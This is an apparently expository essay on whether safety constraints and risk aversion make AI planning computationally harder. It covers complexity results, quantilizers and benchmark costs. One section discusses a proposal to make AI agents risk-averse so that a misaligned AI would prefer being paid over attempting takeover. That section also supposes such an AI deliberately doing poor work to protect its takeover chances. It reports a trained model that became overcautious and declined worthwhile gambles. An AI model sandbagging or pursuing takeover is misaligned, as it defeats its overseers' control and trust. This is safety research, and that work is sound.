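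A designer who wants to penalize variance can often use exponential utility instead. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that for small α, its certainty equivalent is approximately the mean minus α/2 times the variance. For the coin flip, this gives 50 − 0.005 × 2,500 = $37.50, close to the exact $38.

However, exponential utility can't replace a budget. In the example with three jobs, every reward is certain, so a CARA agent accepts all three and uses 60 units, just as a risk-neutral agent would. Its aversion applies only to uncertainty in what its reward measures, so it ignores wear on the machine if the reward doesn't include it.

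### Discounting and learning

Discounting makes the recursion slightly more complicated. If the agent multiplies later rewards by γ at each step, then

CE_α(next + γ · later) = next + γ · CE_{αγ}(later).

The subscripts show the degree of risk aversion, which falls by a factor of γ at each step. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the agent values a flip for $100 at $38 today, but would value the same flip at about $49 22 steps from now. If the number of steps is fixed, the planner just uses a different α at each step. If the process never ends, the best action can depend on the time as well as the state. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz handle risk measures on the total reward by enlarging the state. They also describe an alternative in which the agent applies the risk measure afresh at each step, but the result no longer measures risk in the total.

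Learning can be far harder than planning. Suppose an agent normally breaks even, but a rare accident costs it $1,000. With α = 0.01, the accident multiplies the term inside the expectation by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An accident with a probability of 1 in 22,000 lowers the average reward by less than 5 cents but lowers the certainty equivalent by about $69. The agent would need around 22,000 runs to have a good chance of seeing it once. If the accident cost $2,000, a probability of 1 in 485 million would be enough to lower the certainty equivalent by the same $69.

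The largest possible loss usually grows with the number of steps, so the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with α times the horizon. Marthe and colleagues' error bound for exponential utility also grows exponentially with the range of the total reward. For gambles of around $100, the corresponding factor is only e, or about 2.7. The ease of planning with exponential utility therefore helps most when the agent already has a good model of rare losses, or when the possible losses are not many times larger than 1/α.

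### The proposal to make AI agents risk-averse

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend CARA for AI agents as a safeguard in case an AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such an AI might rebel, and its developers could try to prevent this by paying it to cooperate. This argument for CARA has little to do with how much computation planning takes.

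An AI that is risk-neutral about resources and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success would want more than half the universe's resources in return for cooperating. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would accept much less. Its utility can never exceed 1, so the expected utility of a takeover attempt is at most 0.5. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, the expected utility of cooperating is 0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394, which Thornley and MacAskill convert to a wage of about 10 cents a day. The offer works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, so it would not restrain an AI that was almost certain it would win.

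The exact value of α matters less than one might expect. With an α 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think a very capable AI could easily earn back. An agent with this smaller α is close to risk-neutral in everyday decisions. For example, it values an even chance of $2,001 or nothing at about $1,000. If α is too large, the agent may choose a near-certain $10 from stealing over a less certain $394 from working.

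The cancellation that simplifies planning also makes CARA easier to train. The better of two gambles doesn't depend on what the AI already owns or on any independent income it expects, so trainers can grade its choice without knowing either. Unlike the agent with square-root utility, CARA agents have no reason to abandon their risk aversion when they face the same gamble many times. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that real AIs could only approximate this behaviour, since maximizing expected utility is intractable in general.

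### Whether such agents stay useful

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an agent could prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe and still be suited to running a business, because it is averse to risk only in its own wealth. Hedge funds use bonuses to make traders who are cautious with their own money bolder with the fund's. Developers could design similar incentives for an AI.

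The payment has to cancel out the curvature of the agent's utility function. Let y be a project's profit as a share of the largest possible profit, and suppose the agent receives −100 · ln(1 − 0.9y) dollars. With α = 0.01, its utility from the payment is 0.9y. It receives about $60 for half the maximum profit and $230 for all of it, and it values an even chance of $230 or nothing as much as a sure $60. Maximizing its expected utility therefore means maximizing the user's expected profit, so it can plan the project as a risk-neutral agent would, without extra computation. If the developer instead paid a fixed share of profit, the agent's caution would extend to the project, but planning would still take little computation.

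Thornley and MacAskill also argue that a misaligned AI would be more useful if it were risk-averse. A misaligned AI might deliberately do poor work on tasks that reduce its chance of taking over. If a task would lower that chance from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2% of the universe to do it properly, while a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would accept about $2.

Critics of the proposal doubt that payment works when nobody can tell good work from bad, notably in AI alignment research. An agent that works only for pay has no reason to do better than its evaluators can measure, whereas an agent that cared about the result might. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, once people can judge the work, auditing selected parts in detail, and holding debates in which another AI criticizes the work. If the AI puts the chance of eventual payment at 51%, and good work would remove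 its chance of takeover entirely, the offer has to be worth $394 today, or about $633 if payment comes in five years.

This reply works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for good work than to take over successfully or to be paid for bad work, which is a demanding condition. If bad work has a 70% chance of passing, a 51% chance of payment for good work isn't enough, and offering a CARA agent more money doesn't help. The developer still needs some way to eventually recognize good work. A misaligned risk-neutral AI would be even harder to motivate, though, so this is a disadvantage only compared with an AI that shares its developers' goals.

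Critics also doubt that a very risk-averse AI could handle ambitious tasks that require taking risks to acquire resources, such as running a company worth trillions or trying to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Defenders answer that nearly all people are risk-averse about their own resources, yet they still run companies and negotiate treaties. They also present risk aversion as a fallback, with good values as the main aim of training. The first answer depends on whether training can make a model cautious with its own resources without making it cautious with everyone else's.

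Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that risk aversion could make an AI less useful, because it might refuse an instruction that slightly raised the probability of an outcome it regarded as catastrophic. Paying the AI makes refusal less likely if it could still use the money to soften the catastrophe. An AI that is 90% confident that it could do so would accept roughly a tenfold increase in the risk, but some instructions might raise a very small risk a thousandfold. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal such as maximizing welfare, and prefer AIs that follow instructions within set limits.

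### Training language models to be risk-averse

Trainers can offer an AI only small gambles, so its risk aversion has to carry over to much larger ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and found that its risk aversion carried over only partially to very high stakes (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*).

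Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a less direct method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a short first-person description of an agent with CARA preferences and α = 0.01. A copy of each model, with the constitution in its prompt, served as the teacher. The student, which did not see the constitution, answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, and training moved its answers towards those the teacher would give. None of the questions used the format of the later test.

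Zhang and colleagues' test presents explicit gambles. In one item, the model chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses $70,000 if the chosen gamble fails. A risk-neutral agent prefers the second gamble, while a CARA agent with α = 0.01 prefers the first. The table shows how often each model made the CARA choice under whichever constitution worked best, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

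| Model | Before training | After training | Teacher with the constitution in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% |

The two Gemma models learned to behave almost exactly like their teachers, while the Qwen models learned much less. The format of the test also matters. When Dhoot and colleagues changed it, for example by embedding the decision in a larger task or replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the best Qwen students made the CARA choice about 90% and 95% of the time.

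The Gemma-4-31B student scored highest in the table, but it was too cautious. On favourable bets that only an excessively risk-averse agent would decline, its accuracy fell from 82% to 62%. It also declined all 64 gambles in a test where accepting was correct, although its teacher accepted every one. When asked how much of a budget to invest in a gamble, it always answered zero, though the correct share ranged from 8% to 69%. Its typical answer was two tokens long, so it had evidently stopped doing the calculation that the constitution requires. Because of this flawed training, a company that deployed the model would miss good opportunities that a true CARA agent would take.

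The other three students did calculate, and they chose well-calibrated investments much more often than before, in 56% to 86% of cases. Their median answers also became 3 to 11 times as long, rising from 371 to 3,924 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B, from 735 to 2,451 for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 173 to 1,073 for Gemma-4-12B. In theory, planning with this objective takes only slightly more computation than planning with average reward. Much of the extra length probably comes from the constitution's instruction to write out every step. That instruction applies only to gambles with the agent's own resources, so the overall increase in computation would be small if such decisions are rare.

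The study also gives some evidence on whether a model can be cautious with its own money but not with a user's. Under the constitution, the agent should follow the user's attitude to risk when the user's money is at stake. After training with the study's best constitution, Gemma-4-31B made the CARA choice for a user's money in 26% of cases, compared with 21% before, even though it had become extremely cautious with its own. For Gemma-4-12B, the rate rose from 23% to 57%, so its caution did extend to the user's money. A baseline version of Gemma-4-31B, trained directly on worked examples of gambles, avoided excessive caution almost entirely but made the CARA choice for a user's money 81% of the time.

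General ability changed little. On MMLU-Redux, a broad exam, the average student stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original model for all four models. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose for three models and fell from 42% to about 39% for Qwen3.5-9B. Training on constitutions unrelated to risk aversion produced similar changes, so risk aversion probably didn't cause them. But these exams don't test whether an agent takes worthwhile risks during a long project. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which could make them worse at long projects.

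Ordinary safety training may already make models more cautious. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) examined 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng warn that this caution can discourage valuable risk-taking.

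Many of the newest models are nevertheless close to risk-neutral. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI's models an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued this gamble at 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which their method counts as risk-neutral. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than its competitors, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that larger models do not inevitably become risk-neutral.

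## How hard planning is without safety constraints

The fourth premise is that rivals without constraints face an easier problem. That has been true so far because backward induction plans quickly in any environment small enough to write down. But it needs a list of every state, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a goal that is a sum of separate rewards. The third reply to the argument is that these conditions rarely all hold for realistic goals, and that planning can become NP-hard or worse when just one of them fails, even without safety constraints.

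### Worlds too large to list

Suppose 100 yes-or-no facts describe a warehouse robot's surroundings, such as whether a door is open or a box is on the truck. The description fits on a page, but it allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Backward induction would need a value for each one. Planning researchers write such problems in a language called STRIPS, where each action lists the facts it requires, those it makes true and those it makes false. Deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even though nothing in the problem is random or limited by a budget.

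Adding a budget leaves this problem in the same complexity class. A search that already stores the current state only needs to store the cost so far as well, and a 30-digit total takes about as much memory as another 100 facts. A budget turned an easy problem into an NP-hard one in a small listed environment, but the problem here was already harder than that without a budget.

A listed environment can also be hard if the agent acts for long enough. A horizon of 10³⁰ steps adds only 31 digits to the input, but backward induction would need 10³⁰ passes. The table indexed by remaining budget had the same weakness. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that planning over a fixed horizon is EXPTIME-hard when the rules stay the same at every step. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXPTIME-hard problem, even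 if P = NP.

Compact problems are often much easier in practice than their complexity class suggests. Iterative width search explores states in order of distance from the start and keeps a state only if it makes some combination of at most k facts true for the first time. With 100 facts, it keeps at most 100 states for k = 1 and 5,050 for k = 2. Nguyen (2026) notes in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* that many standard benchmark problems have a small "width" when the goal is a single fact, meaning that a small k is enough to find an optimal plan. With 100 facts and a width of 14, however, the search could keep up to about 5 × 10¹⁶ states.

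Nguyen proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems of width 1 from problems whose width grows in proportion to the number of facts. This holds even if the planner already has the only optimal plan, and even if no reachable state is more than one action away from that plan's path. A planner can still try k = 1, then k = 2, and so on until it finds a plan, but it can't reliably predict how long this will take.

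### What the agent cannot see

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives signals about the state instead of seeing the state itself. For example, a negotiator hears the other side's offers but doesn't know its limits. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With 10 possible signals per step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of signals over 20 steps.

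*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how hard planning is without safety constraints. Deciding whether an agent can achieve a given average reward over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. If the process never ends and later rewards count for less, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case.

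Planning is NP-complete even for an agent that observes nothing. The environment can encode a logical formula, as in Gan and Mandal's proof. It picks one clause at random and hides it, and the agent receives a penalty if the values it assigns to the variables violate that clause. Since the agent can't see the clause, it is sure to avoid the penalty only if its values satisfy every clause.

Bovy and colleagues show that the planning problem remains NP-hard even if the agent sees the true state half the time. The agent may still go a whole run without seeing it, and a perfect policy has to handle that run too.

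They also examine the case where the agent must do well in the worst of several possible environments. A cautious designer might impose this requirement when unsure which model of the world is correct, so this case directly tests the third reply.

| What the agent sees | One known environment | Worst of several environments |
|---|---|---|
| The state at every step | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
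| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The state at random steps | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Signals of any kind | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The argument against safe agents relies on the case in the first row, where requiring caution makes planning far harder. The last row best describes most real situations, and there the requirement does not change the complexity class. The reply still has limits, because caution can make even an NP-complete problem harder, as the third row shows.

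Extra information can also make planning harder. Pla and colleagues study an agent that sees exactly which states it would reach with any short sequence of actions, as a driver might with a very good traffic service. A linear program finds the best policy in polynomial time if the agent sees one step ahead, but planning is NP-hard if it sees two or more. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the agent could receive about 10³³³ different two-step forecasts. It could ignore them and use an ordinary policy, but making the best use of them requires solving the NP-hard problem.

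### Scoring only the best attempt

Planning can also be hard in a small, fully observed environment if the agent's goal isn't a sum of rewards. An important example is the best-of-k objective (max@k). In programming and theorem proving, developers often let a reasoning model write k solutions and count only the best. Some also train models directly for this objective, because training a model to do well on one attempt often leaves its best-of-k score lower than it could be.

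Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the objective for MDPs. The agent goes through the same environment k times, remembers its earlier attempts, and maximizes

E[ max over i of (total reward in attempt i) ].

In their introductory example, the agent chooses a safe or a risky action in each of two attempts. The risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 1/2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise.

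| Plan | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Risky both times | 0.4375 |
| Safe both times | 0.4950 |
| One of each | 0.5875 |
| Safe first, then risky only if the safe action paid | 0.6075 |

The last plan is the best because an agent that already has 1/2 loses nothing if the gamble fails. If the safe action fails, the agent has nothing, and repeating the safe action is better because it is worth 0.45 on average, compared with 0.25 for the gamble. For large k, Poiani and colleagues construct an environment in which an agent that uses its earlier results earns about 24% more than the best agent that ignores them.

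Besides the current state, the agent needs to remember only its best score so far and its running total in the current attempt. But there can be exponentially many running totals, as there were with budgets.

Exact planning is NP-hard even for two attempts. One way to see why is to suppose that the first attempt scored L and that the second will add up n known whole numbers, including each with probability 1/2. If W is the second total, the expected best score is L + E[max(0, W − L)]. A planner that could calculate such values exactly could also calculate

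P(W = L) = E[max(0, W − L + 1)] − 2 · E[max(0, W − L)] + E[max(0, W − L − 1)].

This probability is above zero only if some subset of the numbers adds up to exactly L, and checking this is an NP-hard problem called subset sum. The agent in this example has no choices to make, so the hard part, as with CVaR, is calculating a policy's value.

The probability can be as small as 2⁻ⁿ, so a planner that accepts small errors can avoid the problem. Poiani and colleagues round each reward to a grid and run backward induction with the two totals added to the state. To come within ε of the best value, they need on the order of

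k · H⁵ · S² · A / ε²

operations, if the largest reward for one action is 1. In the small environment with 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, an ε of 1 and ten attempts give 10¹¹ operations, compared with a million for ordinary backward induction. Apart from the factor k, this formula has the same form as McMahan and Zhu's bound for an agent under one anytime limit, which came to 10¹⁰ in the same environment.

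Learning the environment also takes about k times as much data for the best of k attempts as for one. If two buttons each give a reward roughly once in k presses, and one has a slight advantage of Δ per press, that advantage adds up to about kΔ over k attempts. To get within ε of the best, an agent therefore has to detect a difference of about ε/k. Detecting a difference of Δ in an event with probability 1/k takes about (1/k)/Δ² observations, which is k/ε² here. For ε = 0.05, that is about 400 observations for one attempt and 40,000 for the best of 100, ignoring constants. Poiani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor of k in the worst case, and that their algorithm matches this limit when ε is small and the environment's rules don't change from step to step.

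Best-of-k scoring makes planning and learning harder in the same ways as several safety constraints and risk measures do, although it has nothing to do with safety. If anything, it encourages recklessness, because only the best result counts. For example, scoring an agent on the best of ten attempts raises the amount of data it needs about as much as having it average over its worst tenth of runs. A developer who wants the highest best-of-k score on a programming benchmark therefore can't avoid these difficulties by leaving out safety.

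### Goals that do not add up

The economist Modibo Camara gives a much more general result. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, considers an agent that makes n choices between gambles before it learns how any of them turns out. The same random event may affect many of the gambles. The agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function u(x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the payoff from choice i. If the payoffs are interchangeable, as dollars from different investments are, then a polynomial-time method exists only if

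u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ),

assuming P ≠ NP. Such a function is called additively separable. It lets the agent make each choice on its own, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. For every other continuous utility function of this kind, the problem is NP-hard.

Best-of-k scoring is one of the hard cases, because the maximum of several payoffs is not a sum. Suppose a research team can try k of n approaches to a problem, and some of them fail under the same circumstances. To maximize the chance that at least one works, the team has to consider which approaches tend to fail together as well as how often each succeeds.

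Camara's theorem also gives some support to the argument against safe agents. If an agent cares only about its total income, its utility is additively separable only if the agent is risk-neutral. The investment problem is therefore NP-hard for a risk-averse investor but not for a risk-neutral one. Backward induction handles exponential utility easily in other settings, but exponential utility is hard here because payoffs that depend on shared events can't be separated into independent factors.

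Risk neutrality loses its advantage when the goal isn't a sum. A new drug may need a working compound, a factory and a permit, and any two of these may be worth almost nothing without the third. In a race to file a patent, only the winner profits. Even a company that is indifferent to risk in its profits has to plan for combinations like these.

When the payoffs are not interchangeable, Camara finds a larger class of easy problems. Two choices are linked if the agent's utility can't be split into one part that ignores the first choice and another that ignores the second. In Camara's example, sunscreen and winter coats both depend on where the consumer lives, but not directly on each other. The consumer can find the best purchases for each location and then choose the location. Planning stays tractable if these links are sparse enough, a condition Camara calls Hadwiger separability. The proof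 that all other cases are intractable needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

An agent with an intractable goal could replace it with an easier utility function and maximize that exactly. Its choices would look rational, but it might do very badly. An example based on Camara's proof has 100 equally likely scenarios and 98 choices, and the agent's true goal is the square root of its total payoff. In each choice, the agent can take one of two gambles:

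- a common gamble, which pays 1 in scenarios 99 and 100
- a special gamble, which pays 1 in a single scenario that no other choice covers.

The common gamble is better when each choice is judged separately, because it pays twice as often. An agent with an additive utility function therefore takes it 98 times. It gets 98 in 2% of cases and nothing otherwise, so the average square root of its total is about 0.20. Taking the special gamble every time would have raised that average to 0.98.

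A greedy method does better still. It makes the choices in order, counting what it has already chosen but assuming that later choices will pay nothing. It takes the common gamble once and the special gamble 97 times, and scores 0.99, the highest score possible here. Camara proves that this method always achieves at least half the best value when the goal has diminishing returns. For many such goals, including the square root, a tractable agent that exactly maximizes any expected utility can guarantee only a share that shrinks towards zero as the number of choices grows. (This part assumes a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.)

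No continuous utility function accounts for everything the greedy agent does, so the agent is irrational by the usual definition. In the fourth premise, the safe agent's rival is an exact maximizer. For many goals, such a maximizer may therefore not exist, and a rival that did well would be using shortcuts too.

How far this applies depends on whether the agent is free to choose its goal. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011), in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, showed that any finite record of a consumer's rational purchases also fits some utility function that is easy to maximize, so choosing rationally can be easier than the optimization problem suggests. Their result covers purchases within a budget, not the choices under risk that Camara studied. It is also little help to a company whose agent has to pursue a particular goal.

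### Equal classes and unequal costs

The reply shows that the theorems give unconstrained rivals no general advantage, but not that constraints add no difficulty. An unconstrained problem is a constrained problem whose budget is too large to matter, so allowing a budget never makes the worst case easier. Problems in the same complexity class can also take very different amounts of time to solve.

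Some instances of a problem are much harder than others. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) describes an experiment in which people had up to five minutes to solve knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items. The difficulty ratings came from an algorithm that fixes some items first, then fills the remaining space with the items that have the most value per unit of weight. An instance's rating is the number of items the algorithm has to fix before it finds the best solution. The three-job problem has a rating of 2. About 77% of participants solved the instances rated 0, and about 7% solved those rated 4.

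Bossaerts and colleagues conclude that maximizing subjective expected utility is intractable in most situations, for people and machines alike. But both of their examples involve constraints, since the knapsack problem has a weight limit and the other example is a shopper with a budget. Their evidence is therefore more relevant to constrained choice than to unconstrained choice, and supports the third reply less strongly than it first appears to.

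Complexity classes also don't closely predict how well methods work in practice. Pla and colleagues point out that value iteration and policy iteration, two standard ways of solving MDPs, are efficient in practice although neither has a general polynomial-time guarantee. If unconstrained agents have good shortcuts, whether constrained agents can compete depends on whether those shortcuts still work under constraints.

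Iterative width search with k = 1 can miss a plan that fits a budget, because it discards any state that makes no new fact true. Suppose it first finds a short route to an open door that uses 40 units of a budget of 50, and later a longer route that uses 10. It discards the second route because the door was already open in an earlier state. If the rest of the task needs 30 units, only the discarded route would have worked. The planner could keep both routes by treating each of the 51 possible budget levels as a fact and looking for new pairs of facts. With 100 original facts, this would raise the limit on kept states from 100 to 11,476.

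Generating and checking plans can also take a lot of compute. If a language model proposes complete plans and each of ten independent limits rejects half of them, only one plan in 1,024 passes. An unconstrained rival could use its first proposal, or use the same compute to generate 1,024 plans and keep the best. The factor of 1,024 could be much smaller in practice, because real limits may reject far fewer plans and a model that is given the limits can learn to propose plans that satisfy them.

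The two kinds of agent also differ in what happens when they stop planning early. Camara's *Tractable Choice* describes a hypothetical algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. An agent can run it for a minute and fall back on a worse choice if the algorithm hasn't finished. An agent without constraints can use almost any fallback and loses only reward, but a constrained agent needs one that is safe. Doing nothing is often safe, but an aircraft in flight or a robot carrying a patient can't just stop.

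### Restrictions that make search cheaper

Some safety rules reduce computation instead. If an agent has 10 actions at each of 20 steps, it can follow 10²⁰ sequences. Forbidding half the actions in advance leaves 5²⁰, about a million times fewer. This is one reason the agents described earlier, which excluded every possibly unsafe move, could replan so quickly. But an agent loses reward whenever a forbidden action would have been useful, and someone has to know beforehand which actions to forbid.

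A quantilizer is an agent designed to limit how hard it optimizes. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the motivation with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no goal of avoiding an accidental crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as what human traders would do. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

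The random choice guarantees a limit on harms that nobody thought to measure. If q is 10%, every action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and every other action becomes impossible. Average harm, by any measure that can't be negative, is therefore at most ten times what it was under the trusted distribution. With q = 1%, the limit is 100 times, so if human traders cause a crash on one day in a million, a quantilizer causes one on at most one day in 10,000.

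An agent that searches by sampling needs 1/q draws on average to find an action in the top fraction q, and it must also score each draw. The last column shows how many draws give a 99% chance of finding at least one such action.

| Fraction q | Largest increase in average harm | Average draws needed | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 10 | 44 |
| 1% | 100 times | 100 | 459 |
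| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 1,000 | 4,603 |

Greater safety therefore takes less computation here. The same is true of best-of-N sampling, a simpler method that draws N actions and takes the one with the highest score. It is at most N times as likely to pick a particular action as a single draw is, so N also limits the increase in harm. A larger N takes more computation and raises the expected reward, but with diminishing returns, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 10 averages 0.91, the best of 100 averages 0.99, and the best of 1,000 averages 0.999. A rival that used 1,000 draws instead of 100 would use ten times as much computation to raise its average score by less than 1%.

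Real rewards are sometimes spread less evenly. If one plan in a million is worth more than all the others together, an agent that stops at 100 draws will almost certainly miss it. A rival may also have a faster method than random sampling. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options each, a planner that can judge the steps separately needs 200 evaluations to find the best plan, while random sampling would need about 10²⁰ draws. Being able to sample with little compute therefore gives a quantilizer an advantage only when a moderately good action is enough.

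MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers can do badly in repeated games and that they depend heavily on the distribution they start from. An agent that picks from the top tenth of actions at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it was under the trusted model the agent starts from, so the guarantee gives no useful protection against harms that arise from whole sequences. The agent could instead sample complete 20-step plans and pick from the top tenth of those. This would keep the factor at 10, but the agent could never do better than the best tenth of the plans that model would produce.

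Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, adapts the idea to MDPs with discounted rewards. Let x(s) be the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that the agent spends in state s, and z(s) the share that a trusted reference policy spends there. The agent maximizes

average reward − η · max over s of [ x(s) / z(s) ],

where η sets the price of departing from the reference. Kosoy shows that a single linear program finds an exactly optimal policy in polynomial time. It has the same kind of unknowns as the program for expected-cost limits, and it sets them to zero in advance for every state that the reference policy never visits. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a reference policy that visits 200 states removes 8,000 of the 10,000 unknowns. The agent then has less to compute than an unrestricted rival using the same method, but it can never use the other 800 states,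 however much reward they offer.

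## What safety constraints have cost in measured systems

The third premise is that the extra difficulty of safe planning must leave somebody worse off. The theorems don't quantify this loss, so estimates have to come from experiments, which usually measure several kinds of loss together.

As before, U, C and F are the values of the best unrestricted policy, the best safe policy and the safe policy the agent actually finds. Real rivals do not find their best policy either. If an unconstrained agent actually earns G, an experiment measures

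G − F = (U − C) + (C − F) − (U − G).

The new term, U − G, is the rival's shortfall from planning or learning poorly, and it can make the measured gap small or even negative.

To measure the effect of planning hardness, researchers would have to impose a constraint that makes planning NP-hard, calculate C or an upper bound on it, and track how fast C − F shrinks as the agent gets more computation. None of the experiments below does this, but they do show the size of the total gap and often its cause.

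### Simulated robots

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using simulated robots trained on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Lapses such as hitting an obstacle or breaking a speed limit add to a running total called the cost, which has to average below 25 per episode. The paper compares seven safe learning methods with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that here ignored the cost. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, and the results are averages over ten runs.

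The table gives the unconstrained agent's reward, with its average cost in parentheses, next to the highest reward of any safe method that met the limit.

| Task | Unconstrained, easiest level | Best safe, easiest level | Unconstrained, hardest level | Best safe, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to targets | 36.6 (100) | 34.3 | 25.7 (193) | 56.0 |
| Push a block to a target | 64.5 (228) | 64.3 | 49.5 (461) | 40.8 |
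| Circle a point | 127 (45) | 115 | 128 (99) | 58 |
| Reach with an arm | 206 (85) | 177 | 206 (106) | 125 |
| Walk between hazards | 8,262 (15) | 9,137 | 11,025 (37) | 4,303 |
| Move under a ceiling | 5,230 (20) | 4,848 | 3,868 (54) | 2,753 |
| Keep to a speed limit | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 | 2,583 (607) | 903 |
| Walk with some feet raised | 16.8 (60) | 16.6 | 15.6 (136) | 0.1 |

On the easiest level, the best safe method earned at least 86% of the unconstrained reward on seven of the eight tasks. On the hardest level, it earned less than half on four tasks. These figures somewhat overstate how well safe agents would do in practice, because they take the best of seven methods for each task and a developer would not know in advance which to use. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty for unsafe behavior during training, met the safety limit in 23 of the 24 tests but had the highest reward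 among the safe methods in only two.

Some of this is reward that the constraint itself rules out. An agent that earns its reward by moving forward will earn less under a speed limit, however well it plans. The results for the six-legged robot are harder to interpret. On the hardest level it has to keep four feet off the floor, and every agent that obeyed earned almost nothing. Either there is no good way to walk like that, or none of the methods found one.

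In the block-pushing task, poor tuning caused much of the apparent loss of reward. PPO-Lagrangian earned 26.6 on the easiest level, less than half of the unconstrained agent's 64.5. Tomilin and colleagues then changed one general setting, which controls how far the policy can move in a single update. In runs of 300 million steps, this raised the reward from 25.3 to 81.2 while the average cost stayed just under 25. The best safe policy must therefore earn about 81 or more, so at least 55 points of the lost reward were not due to the constraint. The tuned agent also beat the unconstrained one, but the study did not retune the unconstrained agent, which might have improved as much.

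The task of driving to targets shows the opposite error. On the hardest level, the best safe agent earned more than twice as much reward as its unconstrained counterpart. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, since an unconstrained agent can follow the same safe policy. The unconstrained agent must therefore have fallen at least 30 points short of the best reward it could have earned.

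Safe agents can also be more cautious than the limit requires. On the hardest walking task, the best of them averaged 9 on the safety measure, where the limit was 25. With the same total amount of training, some methods did better on this task when the limit applied only in the second half, because the agent then came closer to the limit. But this did not help in general, and on the reaching task it left most of the methods over the limit.

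NP-hardness can explain very little of the measured performance loss from safety constraints. CRAX limits the average cost and lets agents randomize, and constrained planning is tractable in that case. These environments are too large for exact planning even without a limit, so constrained and unconstrained agents both have to approximate.

PPOSauté, a version of an algorithm designed for almost-sure limits, comes closer to the hard cases. It adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes, much as the table for the three jobs did. Its results were erratic. It had the highest safe reward on the easiest reaching task, but met the limit in only a quarter of all tests. With one setting it exceeded the budget, at costs of 84 to 102, and with another it complied but earned little reward or even lost it. This is weak evidence that stricter limits are harder to learn. It has little bearing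 on planning, because the agent was learning from experience and the study checked only whether the average cost met the limit.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15 and 35. Cutting the budget from 25 to 15 lowered the reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. This is consistent with each additional unit of budget adding less reward than the one before, as it does for the best randomized policies. A developer who wants a very strict limit can therefore expect to lose more reward per unit of safety than these averages suggest.

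### How long safe agents train

All the agents in CRAX trained for the same number of steps, and the study does not time safe and unconstrained training separately. Several safe methods train an extra network to predict safety costs, so each of their steps probably takes a little more computation. The choice between unconstrained algorithms can have a larger effect on training time. On the reaching task, PPO finished in 13 minutes, while SAC took 41.

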